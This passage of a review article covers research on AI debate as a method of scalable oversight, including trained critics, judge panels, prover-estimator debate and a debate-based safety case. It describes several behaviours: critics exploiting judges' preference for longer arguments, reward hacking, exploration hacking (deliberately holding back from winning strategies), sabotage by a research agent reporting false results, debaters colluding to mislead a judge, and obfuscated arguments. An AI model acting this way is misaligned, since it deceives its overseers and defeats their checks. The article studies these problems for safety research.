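| More persuasive consultants make judges less accurate | Not repeated; accuracy stayed flat with a fine-tuned judge |
| Debate adds little when the judge can see the whole problem | Partly contradicted in mathematics |
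| Extra rounds rarely help | Confirmed on stories and with the standard maths judge, contradicted with the weakened judge |
| Judges may favour longer arguments | Confirmed, and critics learned to exploit it |
| The debaters' prompts affect the result | Contradicted in mathematics, where training overrode them |

The results on closed tasks conflict less than they appear to, because an experiment with prompted models measures debate only at the point where training would begin. In the DeepMind study, much of the benefit appeared later, as the judge without a critic became less reliable. A prompted experiment could therefore correctly find no gain and still miss the point at which debate becomes useful or a critic takes over.

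Prompt wording mattered a lot in earlier studies, but its effect on debaters mostly disappeared with training in the DeepMind team's experiments. The team told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack as strongly as possible, and after training both groups behaved the same way. It also told some proposers to give wrong answers. Their accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The judge isn't trained in these experiments, so a poor judge prompt would keep distorting the reward throughout.

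Training also complicates the advice that a critic should be better than the judge at spotting errors. Elasky and colleagues, who proposed this, did not study training. The DeepMind team's critic learned to classify solutions correctly when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This fits Kenton and colleagues' observation that judges ignored valid criticism in logic puzzles.

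All these studies trained debaters against model judges, so they don't show whether debaters would learn to exploit people in the same way. Their tasks also had answers that researchers could check. In open-ended research or questions of judgement, a persuasive falsehood may be harder to tell from a good argument. A proposer that drops an instruction to answer wrongly is also weak evidence about how a model that has learned to deceive for its own ends would behave. Such a model could cooperate with its critic to mislead the judge, and the guarantees of debate theory hold only if both sides are trying to win.

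## How have researchers changed their claims and methods?

Khan and colleagues narrowed their paper's abstract after Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called one of its claims somewhat overstated in an online discussion. The first version stated, without naming a dataset, that debate consistently helps both models and people answer questions. Greenblatt suggested limiting the claim to the QuALITY dataset and to debaters who know more than otherwise similar judges, and mentioning negative results on other tasks. The team replied that it had been trying to keep the abstract short and would add caveats.

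The current abstract names QuALITY before giving the accuracies of 76% and 88%. It still doesn't mention the tasks on which debate failed. The introduction says the evidence comes from one domain, but the same sentence concludes that debate enables oversight as models become more capable, which is a lot to infer from one dataset.

The title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, has not changed. Another reader wanted "leads" replaced with "led", because people who work on AI policy may read only the title and conclude that persuasive AI is generally good for truth. Greenblatt thought the title was basically fine. He agreed that titles and summaries often mislead people, but thought a title has no room for caveats and cared more about accurate abstracts, blog posts and talks.

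Lack of space is a poor defence of "leads", since "led" is shorter. Later results also strengthen the objection. When the Google DeepMind team trained critics without a word limit, the critics won almost every debate while the solutions they attacked became less accurate.

Later papers vary in how carefully they describe these experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, write that Khan and colleagues trained their debaters, although Khan's team mainly prompted models and selected among their arguments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, write more precisely that debate has improved accuracy when debaters have more information than judges, but that this improvement has not so far generalized to settings where debaters have little or no information advantage.

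### Looking beyond the judge's accuracy

In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who ran the 2023 experiments with human debaters, explained sandwiching, the usual experimental design. Researchers take an AI system that knows more than a non-expert and test whether a method such as debate lets the non-expert reach an expert's accuracy with the system's help. If it does, experts might be able to use the same method to supervise a system that knows more than they do. In the QuALITY experiments, the non-expert is a judge who can't read the story, and the expert is a person who has read it.

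Kenton and colleagues replaced the expert with an answer key and the non-expert with a weaker model, which made it practical to test nine tasks. But an answer key shows only whether a verdict is right. If a critic objects to a sound step in a solution that has an error elsewhere, and the judge rejects the solution because of that objection, the verdict counts as correct even though nobody found the error.

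Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to expose such cases. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Each question comes with long worked solutions that experts have either confirmed or marked with specific errors. In Kenton and colleagues' study, only the logic puzzles had known errors of this kind, because their wrong answers were altered copies of correct ones.

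Marked errors would also help explain a fall in accuracy on harder questions. Judges might make more random mistakes, which would add noise to a training signal, or debaters might win more often with false claims, so training would teach them to make more false claims. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they know whether the flaws that debaters point out are real.

The datasets focus on errors that produce a wrong final answer, so they are less useful for cases like the maths debate, where the answer was right but the critic accepted a key step without checking it.

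Other researchers changed what they compare. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced accuracy with a measure of how much better a model does when it argues for the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded what each judge believed before the debate, as Rahman and colleagues had, instead of measuring unaided accuracy in a separate group.

Asking each judge before and after the debate shows how many the debate corrected and how many it misled, which an average can hide. It also makes the comparison more sensitive. The rise in people's accuracy after a debate had an uncorrected p-value of about .003, whereas two separate groups of 92 people with the same scores would have given about .025.

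### Panels of judges

The diverse juries that Voudouris and colleagues proposed may not help if the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of three judges is right about 65% of the time, and that of seven judges about 71%. But if a shared bias leaves each judge right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, the majority verdict of seven judges is right on 29% of those questions, which is worse than a single judge.

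*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives the first results on this proposal. The researchers pooled the verdicts of people who had each judged a debate alone. These panels gained about 19 percentage points, both when verdicts were weighted by confidence (45.8% to 65.3%) and when a simple majority decided (43.1% to 62.5%).

Most of this 19-point rise comes from the judges' individual accuracy, which went from about 47.5% to 61.3%, rather than from voting. Pooling their verdicts lowered the first score because it was below 50% and raised the second because it was above 50%. A panel of three independent judges with those accuracies would be expected to go from 46% to 67%. The benefit of the panel itself is the 4-point difference between 61.3% and 65.3% after the debate. The percentages are based on 72 groups, far too few to distinguish a gain of that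 size from chance.

Group discussion did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four who talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. When each person instead deliberated with two models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The design of the model panels helps explain why their verdicts didn't improve significantly. In most panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. The researchers gave two of three judges one belief and the third the opposite. The majority vote usually matched the majority's initial belief, so accuracy stayed near 50%.

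Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = .022). More than half of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5% of those in the majority.

Panels of seven that mixed different models did better. The debate apparently lowered their members' accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, and the discussion that followed raised it to 64.3% (p = .006), a net gain of only 3 points. The mixed panels also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

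These experiments leave the main proposal largely untested. The researchers did not try a vote among diverse model judges, and planting a belief in most of the panel guarantees the shared errors that voting can't fix. The debaters also argued for fixed statements, whereas Voudouris and colleagues worry about debaters who search for the claims a jury is most likely to get wrong.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

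Theorists have worked on a different problem, the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano saw in early debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which, and so loses under the original rules.

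In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that part further. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error. The protocol measures that error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with his probabilities for its parts, except in the last round, when it uses a human judgement.

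Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by at most 1 point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding flaws. But if her claim is true and she knows that its parts are true, Bob can't safely give them low probabilities of being true, because she can point to his mistake.

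The guarantee for an honest prover depends on a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε when each part has at most a probability ε of turning out differently. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, at least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could make the proof fail every time.

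A large ρ makes training harder. If an argument has *d* levels of subdivision, the protocol guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. With three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. In the proof, the bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

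If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error. They also had to correct their main theorem, which was wrong in an earlier version of the paper. That version defined stability by conditional probabilities, while the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each part. The three researchers who found and repaired the error are now co-authors.

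This protocol can help when an honest debater knows that a flaw exists but can't find it. The theory assumes that the final human judgement is correct, so the protocol can't fix failures like those in the logic puzzles, where the debater pointed to the flaw and the judge ignored it.

### What a safety argument would need

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm where it is used. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. The company trains it by debate until it is mostly honest, then keeps training it while it works so that its behaviour doesn't drift.

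The argument relies on prover-estimator debate and on several assumptions about how debaters and judges behave. Experiments have raised doubts about most of them.

| Assumption | Evidence that puts it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Judges make few systematic errors | Model judges favour certain positions, and trained critics learned to exploit their judge |
| A model can imitate human judgement accurately | After debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o was as accurate as people but often made different mistakes |
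| Training leads both debaters to their best strategies | Without word limits, critics won nearly every debate and the other side stopped improving |
| Debaters don't hold back | Chat models often concede or refuse when they have to defend a wrong answer |

Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They say they don't yet know how to rule it out. Chat models that concede a debate are probably following their honesty training rather than exploration hacking. But judges' accuracy can be high in either case, so it can't show whether both debaters tried to win.

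Some researchers expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet, and worry mainly about systematic errors. They suggest running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check people's verdicts, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge. Success in mathematics may not carry over to questions that nobody can check, which matter most.

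Researchers also worry that the truth may be hard to argue for. Recchia and colleagues give the example of guessing the next word in a document. A model may guess well without being able to explain why, and debate might then reward a less likely word that is easier to defend. Buhl and colleagues raise the same concern about research, where good judgement often comes from experience. A dishonest debater could also use one term in different senses in different parts of an argument. This might go undetected in prover-estimator debate, because the judge sees only the final part.

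They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, but they think that steady research could close the gaps.

### Optimistic and sceptical readings

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate despite their results on closed tasks, because they had not trained the debaters and their judges were probably unused to judging debates. They thought a little judge training might be enough for debate to outperform direct question answering.

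In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called those results a little disappointing. He thought models were still poor at debating and judging, and expected debate to need as much investment as developers now put into training on human feedback. He still saw a path forward, but warned that it was unclear how to train a model when both answers are wrong.

If experiments with prompted models are a poor guide to how trained models behave, the gains on QuALITY should be discounted along with the failures elsewhere. Experiments with trained models have since given mixed results. In the DeepMind team's experiments, debate reduced reward hacking on maths problems, but only when the researchers kept the critic's attacks short.

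*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers a different explanation for the failures, which is that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to give up a belief. If so, practice at judging would do little for a model that already knows the subject. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when it spots errors better than the judge does. They therefore recommend testing for that advantage before using debate.

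This explanation is not entirely discouraging, since a person supervising a much more capable system would lack a lot of information. But that person would also have trouble checking the debaters' claims, whereas the largest gains so far came from experiments in which a program verified the quotations.

Kenton and colleagues' prediction about trained judges is still unresolved. Radhakrishnan trained a judge on debates, and Arnesen and colleagues used one trained on human verdicts, but both judges answered questions about stories that were hidden from them. Neither experiment shows whether a trained judge would do better on a closed task with debate than alone.
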